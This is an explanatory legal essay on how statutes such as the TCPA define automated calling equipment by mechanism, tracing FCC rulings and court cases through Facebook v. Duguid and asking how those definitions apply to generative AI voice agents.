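# Laws That Define Automation by Mechanism, and How They Apply to Generative AI Agents

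## How laws define automation, and what generative agents change

Many laws apply only when a machine does something that a person might otherwise have done, such as telephoning a stranger, accepting an order or refusing a loan. These laws have to define the machine, and legislators have often done so by describing how the machines of their day worked internally or by requiring that no person take part. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main American law on automated calls, takes the first approach. It defines an autodialer as equipment that has the capacity to dial telephone numbers and to store or produce them with a random or sequential number generator. Calling software in 2026 can work from an ordinary customer list, compose its own side of a conversation and book an appointment during the call. Some laws do not cover such systems, while others cover them through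 wording written for a different kind of machine.

Suppose a firm selling home insulation uploads a list of a thousand telephone numbers to an AI system and instructs it to arrange home surveys. The system rings every number and holds a different conversation with each person who answers. It may not count as an autodialer, because it took its numbers from a file and generated none. Its voice may not count as a recording, because no sentence of it existed before the call. It is also unclear whether these were calls with no human, since nobody from the firm spoke, but an employee picked the list, wrote the instruction and started the run. In a similar real dispute, a proposed class action in Texas federal court accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of soliciting clients through AI-generated telemarketing, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

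Each of those questions concerns a different regulated object, meaning the thing, act or situation that triggers a legal duty. It might be a piece of equipment, a sound, or the absence of a person. The duty usually falls on the deployer, the person or firm that puts the system to use and on whose behalf it acts. Here the deployer is the insulation firm.

### Who decides what the words mean

In the United States, only Congress can change the words of a statute, but it often assigns an agency to fill in the detail. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, where the TCPA is codified, directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write regulations and lets it exempt some kinds of call. The FCC can also issue a declaratory ruling, which states how it interprets words already in the statute. It did so in February 2024, when its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence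 Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the statute's undefined phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices.

People outside the FCC can ask it to change what its rules cover. The advocacy group Club for Growth petitioned the agency to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including those with AI voices. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) opposes the petition on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center. The FCC was collecting comments in September 2026, and the petition changes nobody's duties until the agency acts on it.

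When someone sues, courts start from the text of the law. In an opinion on FindLaw, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, first divided the autodialer definition into two capacities that a system must have at the same time, then examined the equipment. Troutman (2026), in *NICE WIN!*, reports that a federal court in California applied the definition in January 2026 and held that a click-to-dial system was not an autodialer. Troutman adds that the plaintiff had no lawyer and that no expert examined the system, so the ruling deserves limited weight.

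In June 2025, the Supreme Court dealt with an agency and a court reading the same words differently in *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a dispute about junk faxes. Congress had also defined the fax machine by its mechanism, as equipment that turns text on paper into a signal for a regular telephone line, or such a signal back into text on paper. The FCC concluded that online fax services fall outside the statute. According to Public Citizen's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp*, the trial court followed the agency and certified a class only of people who had received the advertisements on traditional machines. Whether an unwanted advertisement counted therefore depended on the device that received it.

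The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial courts must interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* treats the case as an extension of *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended default deference to reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. The FCC's ruling on AI voices therefore gives plaintiffs a serious argument, but a trial judge may reject it.

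For the insulation firm, the definition determines whether it needed consent before the first call. At the statute's minimum of $500 a call, a thousand calls without consent could cost half a million dollars. Falling outside one definition may not be enough, because the statute covers autodialers and artificial or prerecorded voices separately. National Law Review lists three elements, none involving dialling equipment, that a plaintiff had to plead for a voice claim in a suit filed in August 2025: a call to a residential number, an artificial or prerecorded voice delivering a message, and no prior express consent.

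### Four kinds of definition

A mechanism-based definition classifies a machine by how it works internally. The standard example is "using a random or sequential number generator." Courts disagreed for years about what this phrase covered, even though the appeal of such a definition is that an engineer should be able to apply it. According to JD Supra, some courts included equipment that only stored numbers, while others required a generator. The Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading in April 2021. A year earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?* had attributed the uncertainty to the age of the definition, which dated from 1991 and now had to fit very different technologies.

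A no-human condition makes a rule apply only if no person takes part, or takes a meaningful part, in an act or decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses such a condition for decisions about individuals "based solely on automated processing". The nearest equivalent in American telephone law comes from the FCC, not Congress. The FCC reasoned that cloned and similar AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". That test concerns only the speaking, so it doesn't matter that an employee started the calls, whereas the European test concerns the decision. Because almost every automated process involves a person somewhere, a drafter who wants a no-human condition has to name the step that must be free of people.

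Another approach is to describe what an observer would see a system do, or what the system can do. The FCC wrote of AI "interacting with consumers as though they were live human callers", which a person answering the phone can judge without knowing how the system works. Capabilities can be harder to check. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the EU's AI Act uses similar language. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators and companies define agentic AI, quotes both definitions. To tell a program that infers from one that only follows rules, an investigator probably has to look inside it, which makes the capability definition depend partly on mechanism.

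Definitions by effect depend on what happens to the person affected. The U.S. Code partly takes this approach when it forbids autodialer calls that occupy two or more of a business's lines at the same time. This effect test applies only if the equipment first meets the mechanism test for an autodialer. Equipment without a number generator could therefore tie up a doctor's surgery's lines and stay outside the prohibition, even though the surgery would have the same problem.

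Some duties do not depend on a definition of automation. The TCPA defines a "telephone solicitation" by its purpose, which is to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest. The do-not-call provisions that use this term therefore apply to both a salesman with a desk phone and an AI system.

### Over- and under-inclusive definitions

A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases that cause the harm the rule targets, and over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't. In an invented example, 100 of 200 calling systems make unwanted sales calls and the other 100 make harmless calls, such as appointment reminders for patients. A definition that requires a number generator covers 30 of the harmful systems and 5 of the harmless ones. Lawmakers replace it with "any system that dials without a person entering the number", which covers 95 harmful systems and 80 harmless ones.

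| Definition | Harmful systems caught | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requires a number generator | 30 | 70 | 5 |
| Dials without a person entering the number | 95 | 5 | 80 |

The change covers 65 more harmful systems, but also 75 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rule requires of the systems it covers. A ban would end the clinic's appointment reminders, while a consent requirement would allow them but burden the clinic with asking its patients first. The FCC used this reasoning for AI voices. It accepted that not every AI-generated call deceives or annoys, but answered that consumers could choose whether to receive them.

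Sorting the systems into harmful and harmless is a legal judgement too. The FCC relied on Congress's finding that residential subscribers consider automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". On that view, an AI system that makes courteous calls without the recipients' consent is one of the hundred harmful systems. Someone who thinks the harm lies in deception would classify it as harmless, which would change the definition's score.

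The score can also change while the text stays the same. Perhaps 90 of the 100 harmful systems used a number generator when the legislature wrote its definition, and the number fell to 30 as callers switched to lists. Any definition can become outdated, but one based on mechanism is especially vulnerable because the people it regulates choose the mechanism, and they have a reason to switch components if doing so frees them from the duty.

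Both errors can occur in the same legal text. Osmond and Jego argue that the rules they survey cover AI systems with no distinctive agentic risk and miss the engineering decisions that create it. The FCC faced this difficulty when it tried to define an "AI-generated call". Its proposed rule, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which shares its title with the earlier ruling, covers artificial or prerecorded voices and texts that a caller generates with "computational technology or other machine learning", and names large language models among the examples. The agency asked the public whether this was "overinclusive or underinclusive". "Computational technology" could include programs far simpler than a language model. Yet the proposal covers only outbound calls, as the TCPA's voice restrictions do, so it would not apply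 to the insulation firm's system when it answers the telephone, even with the same model and voice. The FCC intended that limit, to spare ordinary customer-service lines.

### From a script to an agent

Scripted automation is software that follows steps and delivers messages that a person set in advance. A generative agent is an AI system, built on a generative model, that composes its own output and chooses actions, often using external tools, to reach a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which plan and act towards open-ended goals with limited human oversight. In a telephone campaign, both kinds of system go through much the same stages, and a law's wording can apply to any of them.

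| Step | Scripted automation | Generative agent | Wording that could attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Reads numbers from an uploaded file | Reads the same file and may find further numbers | Mechanism: a random or sequential number generator |
| Choice of whom to contact | Follows file order or a fixed rule | May rank, skip or return to people in light of its goal | No-human condition: a decision that no person takes |
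| Dialling | Passes each number to the telephone network | Does the same | Mechanism: capacity to dial; effect: a business's lines engaged at once |
| Speech recognition | Accepts key presses or a few expected words | Turns unrestricted speech into text | Conduct: capturing a conversation |
| Language model | Has none; a fixed branch selects the next message | Composes a reply | Capability: inferring how to generate outputs |
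| Speech synthesis | Has none; plays a stored clip | Produces new audio for each reply | Artificial or prerecorded voice; no-human condition: nobody speaking |
| Tool use | Logs a result or transfers the call | Checks a calendar, books a visit, decides what to do next | Capability: acting towards a goal; effect: a booking that binds someone |

With the scripted system, the firm can hear everything its customers will hear before it makes the first call. Someone records twenty clips and charts which clip follows which, and a lawyer can approve the clips and the chart in an afternoon. A man who answers might say that he rents the flat, so insulation is his landlord's responsibility. If the chart has no branch for tenants, the software repeats its question or plays the next clip.

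The agent processes the same remark in three operations. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A language model, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, takes in the firm's instructions and the conversation so far and produces a reply, perhaps a request for the landlord's number. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. The firm approved a goal and some limits, but not the wording of that reply. Some systems use a single model that receives sound and returns sound, so statutory wording that depends on one of the three operations may have no separate step to apply to.

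If the tenant gives the agent the landlord's number, the agent may then call the landlord. This would be the 1,001st call, to someone who was not on the list and whom no employee selected. A scripted system could make that call only if a programmer had anticipated it.

The listening step carries its own legal risk. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that people are still suing under wiretap laws over voice agents and other AI products that take in and analyse conversations. These claims concern the capture of speech, regardless of where the telephone number came from, so a deployer could defeat an autodialer claim and still have to defend how its system listens.

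Osmond and Jego draw the line between ordinary AI and agents at the last row of the table. An agent runs in a loop in which it acts through a tool, takes in the result and acts again. They say a very large model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with permission to alter a database is highly agentic. If they are right, a definition based on how advanced the model is would target the wrong component.

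They go further and deny that an agent's autonomy is a matter of degree. This is harder to accept, because their own proposed definition refers to "minimal human intervention", which implies a degree. The insulation firm might let its agent book surveys unsupervised but require a manager's approval for every discount. A rule based only on the presence of a loop would treat that arrangement the same as one in which the agent sets prices alone.

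## 1991 to 2018: the autodialer statute and its extension to newer dialers

Congress passed the TCPA in December 1991 and has not since changed its definition of an autodialer, which centers on "a random or sequential number generator". Much of the argument before 2018 was about the word "capacity" in that definition, because a machine can have a capacity that its owner never uses.

The definition matters because subsection (b)(1) of the codified statute makes it unlawful to call certain lines "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". These lines include 911 and other emergency numbers, patients' rooms in hospitals, pagers, mobile phones and any service that charges the recipient for the call. In 1991 Congress made two exceptions, for emergencies and for calls with the recipient's "prior express consent".

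Ordinary home landlines are not on that list. A separate clause covers them, but it restricts only artificial or prerecorded voices, so a salesman could call homes with an autodialer without breaching either provision if he did the talking himself. The equipment definition therefore mattered more as people gave up their landlines, although its wording did not change.

Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the caller acted wilfully or knowingly, the court may triple the award, raising the $500 minimum to $1,500. Under the more lenient do-not-call provisions, a plaintiff must have received more than one call from the same firm within twelve months, damages are "up to" $500, and a firm with reasonable compliance procedures has a defence. Congress wrote no such defence for autodialer claims, so a firm that wrongly concludes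 its equipment is not an autodialer can owe large sums even if its calls caused little annoyance.

Callers usually avoid the restrictions by getting consent, which Congress also did not define. In its first rules, in 1992, the FCC decided that people who knowingly give out their number have invited calls to it unless they say otherwise. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2008) quotes a similar view from a House committee report, that the restriction on calls to pagers and the like does not apply if the person called gave the caller the number for "normal business communications".

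### Why Congress chose the number generator

Congress held numerous hearings on telemarketing in 1991. According to the Federal Register (2003), Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans a day, and that calls that seized emergency or medical lines put public safety at risk. The House committee's report described machines that could each call as many as 1,000 telephones a day. Telemarketers often programmed them to dial blocks of consecutive numbers, which included those of emergency services and unlisted subscribers. According to the Senate committee's report, dialling in sequence could also tie up all of a business's lines and prevent outgoing calls.

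These complaints resulted from how the machine chose numbers. The last four digits of an American telephone number run from 0000 to 9999, so the digits before them identify a block of 10,000 possible numbers. A dialer could count upwards through the block or pick the last four digits at random, so its owner needed no directory and did not know who would answer. At 1,000 calls a day, one machine could call the whole block in ten days, including fire stations and people who had paid for unlisted numbers. If a hospital had forty consecutive lines, a dialer counting upwards would call them one after another.

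Much of the statute's list of protected lines seems to consist of numbers that a machine dialing randomly or sequentially would reach by accident. The ban on engaging several of a business's lines at once is consistent with that reading. For these harms, the use of a number generator was a good proxy, because a caller who generates numbers cannot avoid the fire station, whereas a caller working from a customer list would seldom have a reason to call it.

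Other complaints applied no matter how the caller got the number. Senator Ernest Hollings, the bill's sponsor, complained that computerised calls, which he called "the scourge of modern civilization", interrupted people's dinners and sleep. Owners of mobile phones and pagers often paid for incoming calls, and the charge was the same whether the caller had generated the number or bought it. Senator Larry Pressler, whom the FCC quotes, said the bill would let hospitals, police stations and owners of paging and cellular equipment "eliminate all unsolicited calls". Both sides in the later litigation could therefore accurately quote the history, which supports a narrow account of the harm, in which machines dial without regard to who will answer, and a broad one, in which machines make it cheap to bother people.

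### Lists and predictive dialers

Blind dialling wastes calls on numbers not in use and on people who would never buy. If one generated number in fifty belongs to a plausible customer, against one in five on a purchased list, a firm that generates its numbers has to make ten times as many calls to reach the same number of prospects. Lenders and debt collectors had even less use for a generator, since they wanted to reach particular people. By 2003 the FCC had concluded that calling from lists was more cost-effective. According to a later industry request, the *CI TCPA Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2012), the agency's stated concern was that this shift might let telemarketers avoid the restrictions on automated calls.

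Predictive dialers made calling from lists profitable. A predictive dialer rings numbers from a list and times the calls so that a human representative is free when someone answers. To do this, it dials more numbers than there are representatives. If ten representatives are about to come free and one call in four is answered, the software dials forty numbers, and an average of ten people will answer. About one time in ten, however, fourteen or more people would answer, and at least four of them would have no representative to speak to.

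The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 03-03-038* (2003) was one attempt to reduce calls in which people who answered were met with "prolonged silence or an unexplained disconnection". The number of telemarketing calls was also a problem. The Federal Register estimates that there were 104 million a day in 2003, about five times the 1991 figure, and attributes the increase partly to predictive dialers.

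The FCC responded to the silent calls by barring telemarketers from abandoning more than 3 per cent of the calls that a person answered. Because this rule regulated results, a firm could not escape it by changing where its numbers came from. The agency also set up its side of the national do-not-call registry, which covers calls according to their purpose. Neither measure needed a definition of the dialling machine. But the registry did not cover debt collection, surveys or political calls, and for those the autodialer ban was still the main restriction on ringing a mobile phone.

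### The FCC's orders from 2003 to 2012

The FCC first read the statute narrowly. Its 1992 rules for mobile phones copied the statutory text almost word for word. The agency said that debt-collection calls were not autodialer calls, which it described in passing as calls "dialed using a random or sequential number generator". It also said that the ban clearly did not cover functions such as speed dialling.

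The FCC held in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2003) that a predictive dialer is an autodialer. It later explained that the industry had moved to lists of numbers, but the equipment's basic function, "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention", had not changed. The human-intervention test comes from this reasoning, although the statutory definition of an autodialer does not mention human intervention.

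The FCC had two supporting arguments. First, Hollings had told the Senate that the FCC would have flexibility to consider rules for future technologies. Second, if using a list took a dialer outside the definition, a firm could lawfully call emergency lines and hospitals with that dialer, but not with the same machine without the list. The FCC thought Congress could not have meant that.

The Hollings remark supports the FCC's position less than the FCC wanted, because flexibility over the rules for a new technology does not obviously include the power to rewrite a definition that Congress enacted. The second argument is better, although a list of credit-card customers is unlikely to contain many emergency lines.

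The extension to newer dialers depended largely on a small change of wording. The FCC said equipment need only have the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers", ending the quotation before the words about the generator. It also described a predictive dialer as able to dial numbers "at random, in sequential order, or from a database". The statute uses "random or sequential" to describe the generator, but the FCC's description applied the idea to the order of dialling, and almost any computer can put a stored list in random order.

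ACA International, a trade association with about 5,800 members in credit and collections, asked the FCC to reconsider. The association argued that a predictive dialer is an autodialer only when it generates numbers, and that its members called specific people who owed money. In a ruling released in January 2008, the FCC said the association had raised "no new information" about predictive dialers and affirmed its 2003 position.

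The association did win on consent. The FCC held that someone who gives a mobile number to a creditor, for example on a credit application, has agreed to autodialed calls about that debt. The person had to provide the number during the transaction that led to the debt, and the creditor had to prove it. A lender could now use a predictive dialer to call the numbers on its own application forms, but a collector who had found a debtor's mobile number elsewhere could not. This restored some of the distinction that the number-generator requirement had once drawn between dialing blindly and calling known customers.

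Courts were meanwhile reading "capacity" broadly. In *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster* (2009), a case about text messages, the Ninth Circuit held that a system need not generate numbers and "need only have the capacity to do it" (quoted in JD Supra's *FCC Releases New Clarifications Regarding the TCPA*). Under that holding, a system still had to include a number generator, but did not have to use it. The FCC's references to dialling without human intervention, however, seemed to make the generator unnecessary.

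In 2012 the FCC mostly changed the consent requirements and kept its definition of an autodialer. It began to require written consent for telemarketing calls that used an autodialer or a recording, while oral consent remained enough for informational calls to mobile phones. Late that year, in a ruling that let firms send one text to confirm an opt-out, it repeated that the definition covered any equipment with the specified capacity to generate numbers and dial them without human intervention, even if the numbers came from a list.

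That sentence is ambiguous, and the *CI TCPA Petition for Declaratory Ruling* had identified the same ambiguity in the 2003 order. The FCC may have meant that a dialer with an unused number generator is still an autodialer, or that an autodialer no longer needs a generator. The agency had not said which it meant, and a firm whose dialer had no generator needed to know.

### Potential capacity and the 2015 ruling

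By 2015 the ban affected far more people. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015) reports that fewer than 3 per cent of American adults relied only on mobile phones at the start of 2003, and 39 per cent did ten years later. Complaints about calls to mobiles averaged more than 10,000 a month in 2012. Lawsuits were also increasing, by 70 per cent in 2013 according to a finance-industry group.

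Two app companies, Glide (video messaging) and TextMe (texting), and the Professional Association for Customer Engagement (PACE) petitioned the FCC to limit "capacity" to what a system can do at the moment of the call. The FCC refused, over dissents. It held that capacity includes "potential functionalities", so equipment could qualify as an autodialer even if someone would first have to install software. It said its 2003 decision had already implied this, because a predictive dialer was hardware that needed software to do its job.

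Two of the agency's other reasons were practical. A plaintiff would struggle to prove which of a system's several functions had placed a particular call, and only the firm could easily find out. The agency also warned that under a present-capacity test "little or no modern dialing equipment" would fit the definition. This warning is persuasive as policy but rather awkward as an argument about what the 1991 words mean, because the agency comes close to admitting that the machine Congress described had gone out of use.

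One dissent compared the FCC's reading to the claim that Lambeau Field, a football stadium with 80,000 seats, has the capacity for all 104,000 residents of Green Bay because builders could enlarge it. The FCC answered that a firm can often modify dialling software remotely, at far less cost than construction. It did require "more than a theoretical potential" for modification, which excluded rotary-dial phones. Mondaq's *FCC Digs In Its Heels On TCPA Autodialer Definition* complained, with some justice, that operators of modern equipment could learn little from the example of a device that entered national service in 1919.

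The readings in play gave different answers for quite ordinary equipment:

| Equipment and its use | Generator must be in use | Generator must be present | Generator could be added | No generator needed if it dials without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialer counting through a block of numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive dialer calling a list, with an unused generator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
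| Predictive dialer calling a list, with no generator | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smartphone whose owner taps each contact | No | No | Probably | No |
| Rotary-dial phone | No | No | No | No |

The last column shows a possible compromise, which covers the predictive dialers but not the smartphone. PACE asked for something close to it, a ruling that a dialer is not an autodialer unless it can dial without human intervention. The FCC rejected this as a variation on the present-ability argument. But in the same ruling it repeated that dialing without human intervention was one of the basic functions of an autodialer, and said it would judge the human element case by case, according to how each piece of equipment worked.

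That left firms guessing about which act counted as human intervention. An employee may upload the list, press a button to begin the campaign, or click on each number in turn. The first two happen with nearly every predictive dialer, so they can hardly exclude a system from the definition. Clicking each number seems the strongest case, although someone who clicks a thousand numbers in a row without thinking about any of them adds little except a small delay. The FCC had not said whether the test was about delay, judgement or just a keypress.

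The FCC came closer to an answer when it decided who "makes" a call. It held that Glide made the call if it automatically texted an invitation to everyone in a user's address book with little or no control by the user. TextMe's users had to press an invitation button, choose all their friends or particular ones, and press again to send. The FCC held that these choices "effectively program the cloud-based dialer", so the user was the caller, even though TextMe wrote the message. Responsibility depended on what a person had decided, and about whom, but the FCC did not apply that idea to the definition of an autodialer.

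The FCC also closed a loophole that would have let firms easily avoid the statute by dividing an autodialer's functions between companies. A beauty salon had hired one company to store its customers' numbers, and that company used another to send the texts. The two companies argued that neither of their systems was an autodialer because neither could both store and dial numbers. The FCC held that the combination could be one regardless of who owned its parts, because Congress had defined a "system".

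Smartphones were the obvious difficulty, since an app can make a phone dial numbers automatically. The FCC said it had no evidence of anyone suing an individual over typical smartphone use and would keep watching the complaints, but it did not say that smartphones fell outside the definition.

### What the D.C. Circuit set aside

ACA International and other businesses challenged the ruling in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which decided *ACA International v. FCC* in March 2018. Taking up the smartphone objection, the court reasoned that if capacity includes whatever an app can add, every smartphone is an autodialer. Congress banned "any call" made with an autodialer to a mobile phone without consent, even if the caller doesn't use the autodialer's automatic features. If smartphones count, a person who gets an acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts a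 party invitation would break federal law and owe at least $500.

By then nearly four in five American adults owned a smartphone, whereas Congress in 1991 had been worried about some hundreds of thousands of telemarketers. The court called the reach of the FCC's reading "eye-popping" and held it unreasonable. The absence of lawsuits did not help the agency, because its reading would make most of the population lawbreakers even if the friends they contacted chose not to sue.

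The judges thought the useful question was how much someone would have to do to a device before it could work as an autodialer, which might range from flipping a switch to rebuilding it. They did not replace potential capacity with present capacity. They also noted that a caller might violate the ban only by using the autodialer functions to make the call. The party invitation would then be legal, however broadly "capacity" was read. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly had suggested this reading in his dissent, but the challengers had not argued it, so the court did not decide the issue.

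The court also found the FCC's order inconsistent about what an autodialer must be able to do. Some passages implied that the equipment must itself generate random or sequential numbers, while others implied that dialling from a list was enough. The court said that either reading might be permissible, but that the FCC could not adopt both in one order. It also found it inconsistent that the FCC had treated dialling without human intervention as basic to the definition but declined to make it a requirement.

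The court therefore set aside the FCC's account of autodialers. It also set aside the agency's rule on reassigned numbers, which had allowed a firm to make one call without liability to a number whose new owner had not consented. It upheld the rule that people may withdraw consent by any reasonable means, and the limits on an exemption for certain healthcare calls. It was less clear whether the 2003 and 2008 rulings on predictive dialers had survived, and lower courts soon disagreed.

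### The case for the FCC's reading, and the case against it

The FCC's best argument is that the person who answers the phone cannot tell whether the number was generated or came from a list, and has no reason to care. A predictive dialer can call thousands of people in a short time at little cost to the caller. Each call interrupts the recipient, who in the early years often had to pay for it as well. This was still true after dialers moved from generating numbers to using lists. The FCC also let firms keep using predictive dialers to call mobile phones if they had consent, and after 2008 many lenders could show consent from their own files.

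But the statute already covered the calls people hated most. Its restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices applies whatever equipment is used, so it covered a firm that dialled from a list and played a recording. The extension mainly added text messages, which the FCC treated as calls, and list-dialled calls with a live person on the line. Congress had singled out automated and prerecorded calls as worse than live solicitation. Most people who answer a call from a predictive dialer reach a live person after a pause, and the FCC had already written a rule about the pause.

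In his dissent from the FCC's 2015 ruling, Commissioner Ajit Pai called instead for tougher enforcement of the do-not-call rules and legal protection for carriers that blocked overseas calls with faked caller numbers. He thought the majority had left illegal telemarketers alone and exposed legitimate businesses to lawsuits. But the autodialer ban was worth having for people whose mobiles kept ringing about a stranger's debt. Enforcing the do-not-call rules would not have helped them, because such calls are not solicitations.

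The objection from the text is stronger. The number generator is one of the few specific elements in the definition, yet on the FCC's broadest reading it could be removed without changing the result. Gallegos and Schauf (2020), in *Brief of Midland Credit Management, Inc. as Amicus Curiae*, argued from the statute's history that the generator was essential. The Justice Department (2020) reached the same conclusion from the text, contradicting the position the FCC had defended for much of the previous two decades. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021 that the generator was essential.

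The FCC was probably right that nuisance calls continued after callers moved on from the older autodialers. But the statute gave it only a definition of the equipment to interpret, and each time it read that definition broadly enough to cover a newer dialer, the definition also covered more of the mobile phones people carry.

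## 2018 to 2024: courts require random or sequential number generation

After the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's account of autodialers in March 2018, courts had to work from the words Congress enacted in 1991. The definition covers equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called", and after a comma it adds "using a random or sequential number generator". Judges disagreed about which verb the added words belong to. On the narrow reading they belong to both verbs, and on the broad reading only to "produce". With the implied words written in, the readings are:

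- Narrow: equipment that can store telephone numbers using a number generator, or produce telephone numbers using a number generator, and can dial them.
- Broad: equipment that can store telephone numbers by any means, or produce telephone numbers using a number generator, and can dial them.

A predictive dialer that works from a customer list is an autodialer under the broad reading because it stores numbers and dials them. Under the narrow reading, it is an autodialer only if it also has a number generator.

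### How the appeals courts divided

In the leading case for the broad reading, Jordan Marks sued Crunch Fitness, a gym he had joined in 2012, over three texts it sent him in eleven months. His phone company charged him for each one. To send a text, a Crunch employee chose the recipients, wrote the message and set a time, and a web platform sent it at that time. The platform had no number generator, so the trial court ruled for the gym. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reversed in September 2018.

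In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego, LLC*, Ikuta (2018), writing for the court, found that neither side could make sense of the sentence without adding words to it. Marks objected to the narrow reading because a number generator doesn't store anything. The gym could answer him only by reading "store" to mean storing numbers that a generator had already produced. Ikuta decided the text was ambiguous and turned to the rest of the statute, starting with the exception for people who have consented to calls. She reasoned that a caller who relies on that exception needs a list of those people, so Congress must have expected autodialers to dial from lists. In 2015 Congress had also exempted calls to collect debts owed to the United States, and debt collectors call from lists too.

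The consent argument is weaker than it looks because the same exception applies to calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, so it has a purpose whatever "autodialer" means. The 2015 exemption is stronger evidence, but it mainly shows what Congress believed after twelve years of FCC rulings that treated predictive dialers as autodialers.

The fullest defence of the narrow reading came from the Seventh Circuit in February 2020. Ali Gadelhak of Chicago had received five texts in Spanish with survey questions from AT&T. He was not an AT&T customer, did not speak Spanish and had his number on the national do-not-call registry. AT&T, whose survey tool texted only numbers in its customer database, supposed that there had been a typing error. Barrett (2020), in *Ali Gadelhak v. AT&T Services, Incorporated*, identified four things that the words after the comma might describe. By the end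 of that year, courts had adopted three of them:

| What the words describe | Equipment covered | Courts that adopted the reading | AT&T's survey tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both storing and producing | Stores or produces numbers by means of a generator | Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits | Not covered |
| The telephone numbers | Stores or produces numbers that came from a generator | The trial court in Gadelhak's case | Not covered |
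| Producing only | Stores numbers by any means, or produces them with a generator | Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits | Covered |
| The manner of calling | Calls numbers in random or sequential order | None | Depends on the order of calling |

Barrett, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, thought the grammar favoured applying the words to both verbs. "Store" and "produce" share an object, "telephone numbers to be called", and a phrase that follows a shared object normally applies to every verb before it. To apply the phrase to "produce" alone, a reader has to rearrange the sentence. She also rejected the trial court's reading because it required adding the word "generated".

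Barrett still had to explain how anyone could store a number using a generator. She answered that some equipment in use around 1991 generated random numbers and kept them in a file for dialling later. Gadelhak replied that such a machine also produces its numbers with a generator, so the word "store" would add nothing. Barrett accepted that the word might be redundant, but she did not think this ruled out her reading, since drafters sometimes repeat themselves to avoid leaving a gap.

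The Third Circuit in *Dominguez v. Yahoo* (2018) and the Eleventh in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020) also took the narrow view. The Second Circuit in *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020) and the Sixth in *Allan v. Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency* (2020) sided with the Ninth. A firm could therefore text its customer list without consent in Chicago but face at least $500 a message for doing the same in Los Angeles. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, had welcomed *Marks* because it covered the predictive dialers "that most robocallers use today".

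### Facebook v. Duguid

A Facebook security feature texted users when someone logged in to their account from an unfamiliar device. Noah Duguid received several of these alerts although he had no Facebook account, perhaps because his number had once belonged to a user. He could not get them to stop and sued, arguing that the system was an autodialer because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. The Ninth Circuit, which had already decided *Marks*, let the claim go ahead.

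On 1 April 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, with all nine justices agreeing on the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion adopts the narrow reading, under which an autodialer must be able to use a number generator to store or produce telephone numbers. Facebook's system did not use one for either task.

Sotomayor relied mainly on the series-qualifier canon, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A canon is a rule of thumb for reading legal texts, and under this one a modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series. She gave the example of a teacher who forbids students to "complete or check" any graded homework, using homework-help websites. Readers would understand that the mention of websites limits both verbs, so the teacher has not banned completing homework. Duguid relied on a competing canon, which attaches a modifier to the nearest words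 it could describe. Sotomayor answered that the nearest such words were "telephone numbers to be called", which did not help Duguid because he needed the statute's modifier to apply to "produce".

The Court also noted that Duguid's broad reading would cover ordinary mobile phones. Practically every mobile phone can store numbers and dial them, so its owner might owe damages for using speed dial or an automatic text reply. The D.C. Circuit had worried in 2018 about phones that an app could turn into autodialers, but under Duguid's reading they would qualify without the app. Sotomayor wrote that such a definition would take "a chainsaw to these nuanced problems" when Congress had wanted a scalpel.

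Duguid argued that phones were different because a person operates them. The Court replied that every device needs some human intervention, including Facebook's system, which someone had to program, and it declined to decide "how much automation is too much". In *Marks*, Ikuta had used much the same observation for the opposite purpose, reasoning that because someone always has to switch an autodialer on, a person's involvement could not by itself take the gym's platform outside the definition. After the Court's ruling, the human-intervention test that the FCC had used since 2003 mattered little, because the narrow reading excluded most list-based systems whether or not anyone pressed a button for each call.

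Duguid's side warned that a ruling for Facebook would "unleash" a "torrent of robocalls". According to SCOTUSblog, the Court played this down because the statute would still restrict artificial and prerecorded voices. The Court acknowledged that number generators might be "senescent", or growing obsolete, but said this was an issue for Congress to address.

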